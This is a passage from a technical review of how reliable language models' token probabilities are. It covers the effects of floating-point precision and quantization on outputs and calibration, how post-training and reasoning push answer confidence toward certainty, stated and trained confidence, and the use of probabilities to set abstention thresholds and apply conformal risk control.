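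Yuan and colleagues measured how this affects test scores by running each model in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most probable token, so exact arithmetic would have given the same score every time. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and zero in FP32. The full range in BF16 must have been wider than the "9% variation" often quoted from this result, though 9.15 points is fewer than three problems on this test. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation in BF16 was only 1.04 points.

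The number format also affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which gives shorter answers, but its standard deviation on AIME'24 was only 1.71 points. Reasoning models write much more text, and Yuan and colleagues found that these models' top two tokens are often nearly tied.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, looked for the step at which changing the number format alters a model's output. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in BF16 and FP16 on 100 grade-school math problems. The outputs diverged on 59 problems, and in 30 of these the top two BF16 logits were exactly equal at the point of divergence. Where the outputs agreed, the median gap between the top two logits at comparable steps was 5.9. Errors in the hidden state were no larger on the problems that diverged, so the size of the gap determined whether the outputs diverged.

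They then recomputed the output layer in FP32, but only at steps where the gap was below 0.001, about 1% of steps. Exact agreement between the two formats rose from 41% to 63%, with less than 4% extra running time. Correcting only the top two tokens worked as well as correcting the whole vocabulary. In these cases, rounding in the output layer distorts the probabilities, and rank plays no part. A model could in principle also learn an exact tie, as in the toy network whose logits took only a few values, but higher precision would not break that tie.

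This repair helps only in limited cases. It gained 36 points on Llama-3.2-3B but only 3 on Qwen2.5-3B, and nothing at batch sizes of 8 or more. When Du and colleagues ran every linear layer in FP8, the repair gained one point, because the hidden state had already drifted too far. The two copies agreed completely when both ran entirely in FP32.

Average scores can hide these effects. Qwen2.5-3B solved 27% of 100 problems in one format and 28% in the other, yet its answers to 19 problems changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

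### Fewer bits per weight

Quantizing the weights permanently changes the model. The simplest method divides the weights into small groups and rounds each weight to the nearest of a few evenly spaced values. With 4 bits there are 16 values. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the values are 0.1 apart, so a weight of 0.24 becomes 0.2 and a weight of 0.04 becomes zero.

Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, applied this method to two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. At 8 and 6 bits, accuracy hardly fell or rose slightly. At 4 bits, it fell by 14.3 percentage points for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger. At 3 bits, both models' accuracy was close to chance.

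Other studies found milder effects. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) tested five models with up to 7 billion parameters at 8 and 4 bits and reported mostly minor changes in confidence and calibration. Calibration tended to get worse in Qwen models and better in Mistral. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) found that 4-bit quantization generally raised calibration error and lowered confidence in the true answer, by amounts that varied between model families. Confidence changed most on the questions where the original model was least confident, as expected from the softmax formula.

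### Why the studies disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once confidence and accuracy are separated. If a model is overconfident at every level, its expected calibration error equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Quantization can change either number. Adding the reported error to the accuracy therefore gives the approximate mean confidence in Khan and colleagues' experiment:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence |
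|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, 16 bits | 0.494 | 0.182 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 4 bits | 0.351 | 0.332 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 16 bits | 0.674 | 0.240 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 4 bits | 0.618 | 0.284 | 0.90 |

Confidence in the chosen answer barely moved. The calibration error rose because the models got more answers wrong without becoming less sure of them.

In other models, confidence falls too. In the 4-bit version of Llama-2-7B that Singh and Sajjad tested on toxic comments, accuracy fell by 14% and confidence by 13%, so the gap between the two should have changed little. Their 4-bit Mistral lost 10% in confidence on HellaSwag, while accuracy in most of their tests fell by only 1–4%. An overconfident model with losses like these would become better calibrated, even though it is slightly less accurate. A lower calibration error after quantization is therefore no evidence that the model is as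 capable as before.

"Confidence" in these studies can also mean either the probability of the true answer or the probability of the answer the model chose. Proskurina and colleagues report that after quantization, LLaMA-7B's average probability on HellaSwag fell from 56.8% to 53.7% for the true answer, but only from 96.8% to 96.5% for the chosen answer. These figures come from scoring whole sentence endings, whose probabilities are products of many token probabilities. Small differences per token compound until one ending has a probability near 1, where noise hardly changes it. Changes are easier to detect in studies that use the probability of a single letter or word.

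Quantizing to 4 bits also isn't equally severe in every study. Proskurina and colleagues used GPTQ, a method that uses sample text to reduce rounding errors, whereas Khan and colleagues used plain rounding on much smaller models. Comparing models at equal accuracy loss would be fairer than comparing them at equal bits. But no such comparison explains why confidence falls along with accuracy in some model families and stays the same in others.

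The effect of quantization on how well confidence tracks correctness can look different depending on the metric. Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct the same 3,000 trivia questions at about 5 bits and at 16 bits. By AUROC, the four subjects ranked the same at both precisions, with confidence separating right answers from wrong ones best in the arts and worst in science. On a second metric, which divides a similar quantity by a measure of task performance, the arts went from last at 5 bits to first at 16 bits. The divisor fell from 0.89 to 0.56 and the quantity it divides rose from 0.54 to 0.86, so both contributed about equally to the change. AUROC is the safer choice here, although keeping four subjects in order is a modest test of stability.

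Some of what looks like lost knowledge in a quantized model is a preference for one answer letter. In one example from Khan and colleagues, about what would be most useful during a power failure, the 16-bit version of Qwen3-0.6B chose flashlights and batteries in all four orders of the options. The 4-bit version chose option A every time, regardless of its content, so it was right once. Averaging the model's probabilities over the four orders cancels this preference. Across all questions, averaging raised the 4-bit model's accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and lowered its calibration error from 0.33 to 0.09. The part of the miscalibration that averaging removes is an artifact in the sense used here. Random noise in the weights produced a similar preference in one of two trials, so the effect may not be specific to rounding.

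A quantized model can have similar accuracy to the original and still give different answers. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two versions of a model are each right 60% of the time, they could both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions. They found that quantized models behaved differently from the originals even where average accuracy stayed similar.

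### Disagreement between two precisions

Since quantization moves the answers a model is least sure of, the movement itself might help to detect errors. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with the same two Qwen3 models. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a second copy with fewer bits read the same prompt. The error score was one minus the probability that the second copy gave to the first copy's answer. They chose the best second copy, which had 6 bits, on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half:

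| AUROC for detecting errors | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with the 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Confidence measures and disagreement combined | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Disagreement after shifting the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The disagreement carries information about errors, but the entropy already contains most of it. Combining the two added 0.009 for the smaller model and 0.003 for the larger, and the larger model's gain is within the margin of error.

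The softmax may explain this. If rounding adds about the same amount of noise to every question's logits, mid-range probabilities will change most, and entropy is already high there. Disagreement and entropy had a rank correlation of 0.83. Disagreement can add information only where rounding changes an answer's probability more than its original value would predict. In one such case, the 8-bit copy gave a wrong answer about the philosopher Mill a probability of 0.894, but the 6-bit copy gave it only 0.361.

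Khan and T found no sign that rounding is a special disturbance. On the smaller model, random noise of the same strength as 4-bit rounding gave an average AUROC of 0.597, compared with 0.550 for rounding, though results varied widely between draws of the noise. With a 3-bit copy, one disagreement measure had an AUROC of 0.41, which is worse than chance. The 3-bit copy's answers were nearly random, so it disagreed most with the 8-bit copy's most confident answers.

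They also tried the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information among several models, on four 4-bit copies. Its AUROC was 0.500, which is chance. These copies were badly damaged, so this is a harsh test. But even good copies of one model can't substitute for independently trained models, because they come from the same training and mostly share its gaps in knowledge.

Shifting the order of the options worked much better, though it needs a full 8-bit pass, which reads about a third more weight data than the 6-bit pass. It also tests whether the answer depends on its position, which the entropy doesn't measure. Calibration alone didn't require a second pass. A simple correction to the 8-bit model's own confidence measures, fitted on half of the questions, lowered the smaller model's calibration error from 0.181 to 0.014.

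### How large a difference has to be

How large a difference in probability must be to mean anything depends on the number format and on how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1. Wu and Xu's measurements give a rough minimum for each format. On 95% of their questions, switching from FP32 changed probabilities by at most about 0.4 percentage points in FP16, 3 points in BF16 and 12 points with FP8 weights. If a BF16 model gives an answer 52% on one server and 50% on another, the difference is within the noise.

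Two tokens can be ranked reliably only if the gap between their logprobs, which equals the gap between their logits, is large enough. In Wu and Xu's tests, a gap of at least 0.25 was enough in BF16 with fused attention, and a gap of at least 1 was enough with FP8 weights. If the two tokens share all the probability, these minimum gaps correspond to splits of 56% to 44% and 73% to 27%. A 53% to 47% split in BF16 can amount to a single rounding step.

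Since those figures come from one model, it is better to measure the noise directly:

1. Run the same prompt about 20 times, each time with different companions in the batch or a different batch size. Identical repeats can agree exactly and still be wrong.
2. For each run, record the difference between the logprobs of the two answers, and compute its standard deviation, σ.
3. Treat the ranking as reliable only if the average difference is larger than 2σ.

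With σ = 0.06, for example, a logprob difference of 0.10 (52.5% against 47.5%) fails the test and one of 0.30 (57% against 43%) passes. A comparison between two prompts has noise on both sides, so the limit rises to about 2.8σ, which in this example is 0.17, or roughly 4 percentage points near 50%.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) supports the choice of 2σ for quantized reward models, which score answers for use in training. If the noise follows a bell curve, a difference of 2σ has a 2.3% chance of changing sign. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89–100% of the changed preferences had an original difference below 2σ. In all 30, the bell curve predicted more changes than occurred, so the rule is slightly conservative.

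Repeated runs can't reveal errors from quantized weights, because every run uses the same rounded weights. To detect these errors, one can run the original model on a few hundred of the same questions and compute the average total variation distance between the two models' token probabilities. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) found that the share of top tokens that change is close to this distance. According to *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), the median ratio of the two was 1.05 over 802 altered copies of 19 models. An average distance of 0.04 suggests that about 4% of top tokens will differ. Any cut-off for accepting answers must also be reset at the precision in use, as in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026).

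Averaging over many questions removes much of the noise from batching, but it doesn't remove a systematic shift such as the 4-bit model's preference for one letter. Shuffling the options is a better check for that.

Users of a closed model usually can't choose the number format, but they may be able to infer it from the logprobs. If the differences between the top tokens' logprobs are always multiples of 0.125 or 0.0625, the service probably rounds its logits to BF16. When such a service reports equal logprobs for two tokens, their logits may have differed slightly before rounding, and the logprobs can't show which was higher.

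## What instruction tuning and reasoning do to the probabilities

Rounding usually moves a probability by a few percentage points, but post-training or a long stretch of reasoning before the answer can move it from 60% to nearly 100%. If less certain answers still score lower than more certain ones after this shift, a simple remapping can restore the scale, as it could for Score A in the earlier six-answer example. But if right and wrong answers all end up at the same value, no remapping can separate them.

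### What a reward favors

Suppose a question has two possible answers and, given everything the model has learned, the first has a 60% chance of being right. Let q be the probability that the model gives the first answer. If training pays one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This rises in a straight line until q reaches 1. The log loss, by contrast, is lowest at the true frequency of 0.6 and grows without limit as q approaches 1:

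| q | Expected reward | Expected log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.520 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.580 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.598 | 1.848 |

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback may worsen calibration because it trains models to maximize reward. If an answer is right in 60% of similar cases and wrong in 40%, a model that maximizes reward gives that answer every time.

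A different reward can avoid this problem. If the model also states a confidence v, and training uses the Brier score as a penalty, the expected penalty for an answer with a 0.6 chance of being correct is 0.6(1 − v)² + 0.4v². This is 0.40 at v = 1 and lowest, at 0.24, when v = 0.6. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes an early method that used this rule to teach GPT-3 to attach a probability to each answer.

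The penalty for departing from the pretrained model, which led to the factor exp(r/β) for Maya's die, softens the push toward certainty. Suppose the original probability p of the first answer equals its chance of being right. The gap between the two answers' logits then becomes

log(p / (1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β

This increases with p, so the ranking stays the same. With β = 0.1, original probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become 0.917, 0.992 and 0.99996. With β = 0.02, all three exceed 0.9999, and a program that prints three decimals shows 1.000 for each. But the logit gaps are 10.4, 20.8 and 42.2, so someone who can see the runner-up answer's logprob can still rank the three questions.

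In this ideal case, post-training rescales the probabilities without changing their ranking. Real training can change the ranking too. If developers reward a model on far more math problems than history questions, a math answer that started at 0.6 could end up with a higher probability than a history answer that started at 0.7. The ranking would then hold within each subject but not across subjects.

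### Fifteen chat models

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2025), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on five multiple-choice question sets with two prompt phrasings. They recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Most models gave probabilities above 0.95 even where they were right only 60% of the time.

The probabilities still helped to tell right answers from wrong ones. Leaving out the Falcon and Llama 2 models, which were among the weakest, 197 of 200 tests beat random ranking by a margin that chance would almost never produce. More accurate models also ranked their answers better, with a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy and AUROC. Calibration error had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07). These are seven of the 15 models, with the AUROC of the top token's raw logit for comparison:

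| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 40.4% | 0.569 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 58.5% | 0.713 | 0.689 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.1% | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.602 | 0.612 |
| Yi 34B | 70.1% | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 0.833 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 0.842 | not available |

Plaut and colleagues take the first correlation to mean that the uncertainty information in the probabilities gets more refined as models improve. Some of the correlation probably comes from guessing. Suppose a model has learned 20% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options, and its scores perfectly separate learned answers from guesses. It gets 40% right, but half of those are lucky guesses that no score could separate from unlucky ones, so its AUROC can't exceed 0.75. For a model that has learned 80% of the answers, the limit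 is 0.97. AUROC can therefore rise with accuracy even if the scores get no better at separating learned answers from guesses.

SOLAR, Mixtral and Yi 34B don't fit the trend. Their probabilities rank answers worse than those of Llama 3.0 8B, a less accurate model. They are also the only three of the 13 open models whose raw logits did better than their probabilities. Saturation may have removed some information from their probabilities, though for two of the three the difference is only about 0.01. The logits did worse in the other ten models, which is some evidence against the idea behind LogTokU that the size of the logits carries evidence the softmax discards.

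The study can't show what post-training changed because Plaut and colleagues left out base models after failing to make many of them answer in the required format. Nakkiran and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause, because they compared pairs of models and found that calibration was usually good before post-training and poor after it. Calibration can still improve in later versions, as the Llama 3.1 models had much lower calibration errors than the Llama 3.0 models at similar accuracy.

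### Why the answer is nearly certain after reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning it has just written. The probability that matters to a user is an average over all the reasoning traces r that the model might have written:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(r | question) · P(answer | question, r)

Suppose 60% of a model's reasoning traces on a word problem conclude that the answer is 18 and 40% conclude that it is 24. After a trace that ends with "so she has 18 eggs left", the token "18" in the final answer gets a probability of perhaps 0.999, because it only repeats the conclusion. The same happens with "24" after the other traces. A user who looks at one answer sees near certainty in both cases, although the model's overall probability for 18 is about 0.6. The token's probability can be just as high when the reasoning is wrong,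 because a mistaken conclusion is as easy to copy as a correct one.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) calls this implicit answer conditioning and tests it on models that answer questions about images. It measures ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. On MathVista, a set of visual math problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right 63.6% of the time, and its answer probabilities had a ratio of 0.432. The version trained to reason was right 80.3% of the time, but its ratio was only 0.011, which made its answer probabilities almost useless for finding mistakes.

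For 3,900 questions where the reasoning trace mentioned the predicted answer, they then masked each mention and recomputed the answer's probability. The ratio had been 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it, and masking brought it back to 0.475. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the results were less clear on MathVista, where random masking alone did a lot of damage.

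The effect depends on how early and how often the answer appears in the trace. Length alone doesn't explain it, since longer traces went with lower confidence. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models wrote 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. By the end of the trace, the answer may have been in the context for thousands of tokens.

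The uncertainty in the example has moved into the choice of trace, and repeated sampling can recover it. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B on MathVista, agreement among ten sampled answers had a ratio of 0.767, up from 0.345 for the ordinary version. But on a pet-breed naming task, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, the ratio for agreement fell as well.

### Signals spread over the trace

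Some of the uncertainty also shows in the probabilities of the reasoning tokens. *On Calibration of Modern Language Models*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, reports that individual token probabilities saturate on math problems, while patterns over the whole trace give a more reliable signal. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, give detailed results for what appears to be the same study. They compared the average probability of the answer tokens with the average over the full response. As before, adding the calibration error of an overconfident score to the accuracy gives its approximate mean:

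| Model and test | Accuracy | Error, answer tokens | Implied mean, answer tokens | Error, full response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.166 | 0.99 | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.622 | 0.97 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.042 | 1.00 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking, GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.190 | 1.00 | 0.144 |

Llama assigned its answer tokens almost as high a probability on the harder test, where it got about two thirds of the problems wrong, as on the easier one.

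The average over the full response had a lower calibration error in all 15 combinations of model and test. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because reasoning contains many harmless choices of wording, such as "At" or "After", which lower every score. On GSM8K, giving 0.88 to all of Llama's answers would produce an error of 0.056, about the same as the actual error. A more convincing result is that the running averages for right and wrong responses started out together, then on average rose for right responses and fell for wrong ones. This shows that the trace contains some information about correctness.

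Trace length could explain even that. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) warns that the way a method scores chains can create a length effect that looks like a signal about correctness. Hard problems tend to need longer traces and produce more errors, so any score that depends on length will predict errors to some extent. Comparing right and wrong traces of the same length would rule this out.

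Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a model's near certainty can be fragile. They kept the reasoning fixed, randomly switched off parts of the network, and recomputed the answer tokens several times. Confidence was about the same in each pass, but the passes disagreed with one another. A confidence score based on this disagreement lowered Llama's calibration error on GSMHard from 0.622 to 0.152. However, they chose the share of the network to switch off separately for each model and test, which makes a low error easier to reach.

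### Confidence stated in words

A model can also state its confidence as a number. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that these stated numbers were often better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, which they estimated from ten sampled answers because many services didn't provide logprobs. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 for the sampled probabilities and 0.024 for the stated ones. Asking for several guesses helped further, reducing ChatGPT's error on science questions from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four.

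The ranking improved much less. On a measure based on plotting accuracy against the share of questions answered, GPT-4 scored 0.950 on TriviaQA with sampled probabilities and 0.937 with stated ones. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence scored 0.622, against 0.462 for sampled probabilities. Stated confidence therefore mainly corrected the scale of the probabilities on ordinary trivia, but it seems to have added information on questions about common misconceptions.

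More recent results range from excellent to useless. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 for self-reported confidence in two model families on 100 TriviaQA questions, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement among samples. The models made only nine and eight errors, so a few questions could change these figures a lot. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning also shifted the confidence scores by 0.043 to 0.084 on average and moved 4–9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

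At the other extreme, *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) found a correlation of only 0.04 between stated confidence and accuracy. The study used small models and harder questions, and asked the models to state their confidence before answering. Smolin and Wilder's results for highly capable models are closer to Meyer and colleagues', so small models may mostly lack the ability to state their confidence accurately.

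Reasoning can inflate stated confidence too. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives an example in which gpt-oss-20b reasons about when a researcher received an honor. The model moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" while inventing supporting details, but 2005 was wrong. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) sketches a proof that longer reasoning raises confidence without changing the chance of being right, assuming the model picks an answer at the start and never changes it. Models do sometimes change their answers, and *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found that on tasks with several solutions, long reasoning made models less overconfident as the tasks got harder, while short reasoning did not.

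### Teaching a model to predict its own accuracy

One remedy for models that state their confidence badly is to train them. Yax and colleagues did this with ten open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and examined what the models had learned. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. Yax and colleagues defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model assigned to the correct option. They added small adapters and a linear probe to each model, trained these to predict its accuracy before it answered, and tested them on topics left out of training.

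The correlation between confidence and accuracy on these topics was 0.73, far above the 0.04 for untrained stated confidence. But the trained confidence often followed something else, which Yax and colleagues call output consistency. For M options, it is

1 − H / log M

where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over the options. It is 0 when all the options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. Its consistency is 0.88, whichever option it favors. Its accuracy is 0.97 if it favors the right option and 0.01 if it favors a wrong one.

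When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some medical topics and tested on others, its trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It gave high confidence to many questions on which it consistently chose a wrong answer, and it never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the rate for random guessing. In arithmetic, its confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

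Yax and colleagues attribute the reversal to how similar the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic models had trained on easy addition and harder multiplication, among other things, before being tested on easy multiplication, whereas ophthalmology has less in common with the other medical topics. When the arithmetic models answered science or medical questions, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to consistency on questions further from the training questions (a correlation of 0.49). Confidence also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

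A probe at the end of the network could be reading consistency from the hidden state that produces the logits, so Yax and colleagues repeated the training with the probe halfway through. Confidence still tracked consistency but mostly stopped tracking accuracy. Well before the output layer, the models seem to have some estimate of how concentrated their answers will be.

They compare the general signal to introspection and the local one to an outside observer who has learned which topics a model is good at. Introspection carries over to new topics, unlike the observer's knowledge, but a model can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. Suppose 80% of a model's highly consistent answers on a new topic are right. Without other evidence, the best confidence for each of those answers is 0.8, including the wrong ones. Training can correct the confidence scale in this situation, but it can't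 separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

This also limits what such training adds to token probabilities. Consistency is a function of those probabilities, and a correlation of 0.94 means the two signals share about 88% of their variance. On unfamiliar topics, the probabilities of the options already provide most of the information that the trained probe does. Sampling more answers doesn't help with these errors either. In Meyer and colleagues' study, all the samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

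These findings come from models that Yax and colleagues stored in 4 bits and tested without reasoning. Larger models might detect signals of error that these models missed. Two of the ten models were base models, so we shouldn't attribute confident errors of this kind to post-training alone.

### How to tell loss from rescaling

A low calibration error after a correction doesn't show that the scores still distinguish correct answers from mistakes. Ma and colleagues lowered the calibration error of Qwen3-8B-Thinking's answer tokens on GSMHard from 0.190 to 0.034 by fitting a new scale to labeled examples. Since nearly all the original scores were about 1.000, the correction could have produced this drop just by replacing them with the model's average accuracy of 0.81. The corrected scores would then be no better than the earlier Score B at detecting mistakes.

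Ma and colleagues found that a calibration correction fitted on one test often doesn't work on another. For Llama-3.1-8B, a correction fitted on GSMHard raised calibration error on GSM8K by 0.189. If post-training had only applied one fixed rescaling to calibrated probabilities, the correction should have worked on both tests. However, the model produces these scores after reasoning, so post-training may not be responsible.

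Comparing a base model with its chat version is a more direct test. Tian and colleagues did this for Llama 2 70B and found that reinforcement learning generally worsened both its calibration and its curve of accuracy against questions answered. That curve also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so a lower curve doesn't prove that the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones less well.

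A better test would give the base and post-trained versions the same questions and score the *same* answer in each. Suppose the base model is calibrated and gives 0.6 to 1,000 answers and 0.9 to another 1,000. Its AUROC is 0.70. If post-training turns these scores into 0.95 and 0.999, the AUROC stays at 0.70 and the change is only a rescaling. If both scores become 0.99, the AUROC drops to 0.50. Researchers can avoid the format problem that stopped Plaut and colleagues by ending prompts with "Option (", as Yax and colleagues did. This makes a letter the natural next token for either kind of model. Researchers should also record logit gaps at high precision, because rounding probabilities near 1 could look like lost information.

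They could then fit two predictors of correctness on half the questions, one using only the chat model's score and the other using both models' scores. If the second does better on the remaining questions, the chat model's score has lost information that the base model's score still contains. A probe on the chat model's hidden states, or repeated sampling, might recover that information, which would mean that it is still in the model but no longer in that token's probability. If neither does, there would be a strong case that post-training destroyed it.

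## Using token probabilities to abstain and to monitor

Many systems use a model's probabilities to decide which answers to release, which to withhold and which to send to a person. The right threshold depends on how serious an error would be and on how often answers at each confidence level are correct.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs k points, and abstaining earns nothing. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected value of

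p − k(1 − p)

which is at least zero when

p ≥ k / (1 + k)

The threshold is 0.5 if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, 0.75 if the penalty is three times the reward, and 0.9 if it is nine times the reward.

At k = 3, a model that gives an answer a probability of 0.80 should answer, for an expected gain of 0.2 points. But if its "80%" answers are right only 60% of the time, each one loses 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining would be better. Labeled data can repair the threshold. These are invented results for 400 answers, 100 at each level of confidence:

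| Model's probability | Right answers out of 100 | Points at k = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 60 | −60 |
| 0.90 | 70 | −20 |
| 0.95 | 78 | +12 |
| 0.99 | 90 | +60 |

A threshold of 0.75 applied to the model's own probabilities accepts all 400 answers and loses 8 points. Raising it to 0.95 produces a net gain of 72 points, although the probabilities are as inaccurate as before. The best threshold depends on the accuracy at each probability level. The top three levels together are right 79% of the time, which is above 75%, but the answers at 0.90 still lose 20 points.

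Moving the threshold or answering a fixed share of questions, such as the most confident half, requires only good discrimination. If k varies from question to question, a single threshold isn't enough, and the user needs the accuracy at every level, which is in the middle column. At k = 1, questions at all four levels are worth answering, while at k = 9 the top level only breaks even. If the model gave all 400 answers a probability of 0.99, the user could only accept all of them or none, and would need a different score, such as agreement among repeated samples.

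Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, used a ranking in this way. They had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price and computed its confidence from the probabilities of the answer tokens. The most confident fifth of the predictions were right 64.7% of the time and the least confident fifth about 51%. In a trading test, they set the confidence threshold on a rolling window of past data. Trading only on confident predictions raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 4.24 to 5.15. At 64.7% accuracy, answering gains points on average only if k is below about 1.8, so at k = 3 even the most confident fifth would lose points on average.

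### Limiting the error rate

Users who can't put a number on k may still know what error rate they would accept. Conformal risk control finds a threshold for them from a labeled calibration set. In one common version, the user chooses a maximum error rate α and a failure probability δ, and the procedure has three steps:

1. For each candidate threshold, count the calibration questions that the model would answer, n, and the errors among them, e.
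2. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. This is the rate at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of only δ.
3. Among the thresholds whose bound is at most α, take the one that answers the most questions.

With α = 10% and δ = 5%, the bound for 25 answers with no errors is 11.3%, so the procedure can't accept that threshold. It needs at least 29 answers, even if all are right. With 500 answers, it allows about 38 errors, or 7.6%.

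The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on the questions the model answers will be at most α. This holds even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because a score that ranks answers badly leads to more abstention. However, the calibration cases and future cases must be exchangeable, as if they came from randomly splitting a single pool. The guarantee covers only the average over all answered questions, so errors could still be far more common in one group.

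Salem, Pontes and colleagues test the procedure in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, a study from July 2026. They used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, half for calibration and half for testing, and repeated the random split 500 times. The limits were again 10% and 5%:

| Model | Error when answering everything | Share answered with a threshold | Error among those answers |
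|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 12.6% | 84.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 69.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 22.3% | 29.4% | 5.4% |

The average error was well within the 10% limit, but the measured error exceeded it in 9–11% of the splits, about twice the allowed share. A likely explanation is that choosing the most permissive of 100 candidate thresholds favors those that passed by luck, and that the test half adds its own sampling noise. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the excess to small calibration sets, which make the bound loose, but a loose bound should make violations rarer.

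They then broke the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and testing on a set in which half the questions were hard and only 17% were easy. If a model's accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time on easy questions, 8% on medium and 20% on hard, this shift raises its average error from 10% to 13% with no change in the model. In the experiment, the error exceeded the limit in 47% of the trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma.

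Questions counted as hard when the model itself had low confidence, which could have exaggerated the effect. When another model's scores defined difficulty, the violation rates were still 31–39%. Fitting a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced them to 2% or less for Qwen and Llama. Salem and colleagues also propose a more elaborate set of thresholds for nested groups. With these, the two models had no violations on the ordinary splits but answered only 48% of the questions. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that a single threshold protected the groups about as well when it was strict enough that the models answered equally few questions.

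### Changes that require a new threshold

A threshold is fitted to one model's scores under one set of conditions. A new model, prompt or number format can change the scores or the accuracy at a given score. The old threshold then accepts a different set of answers, with an unknown error rate.

Changing the prompt caused one of the largest failures in Salem and colleagues' study. At Qwen's original threshold, 7.3% of the answers it gave were wrong. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the error at the same threshold rose to 20.3%. Refitting the threshold brought the error down to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions instead of 67%. With a formally worded prompt, the error at the original threshold was 7.8%, so no refitting was needed. Since nobody can tell in advance whether a new prompt will require refitting, it is safest to check each one on labeled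 data.

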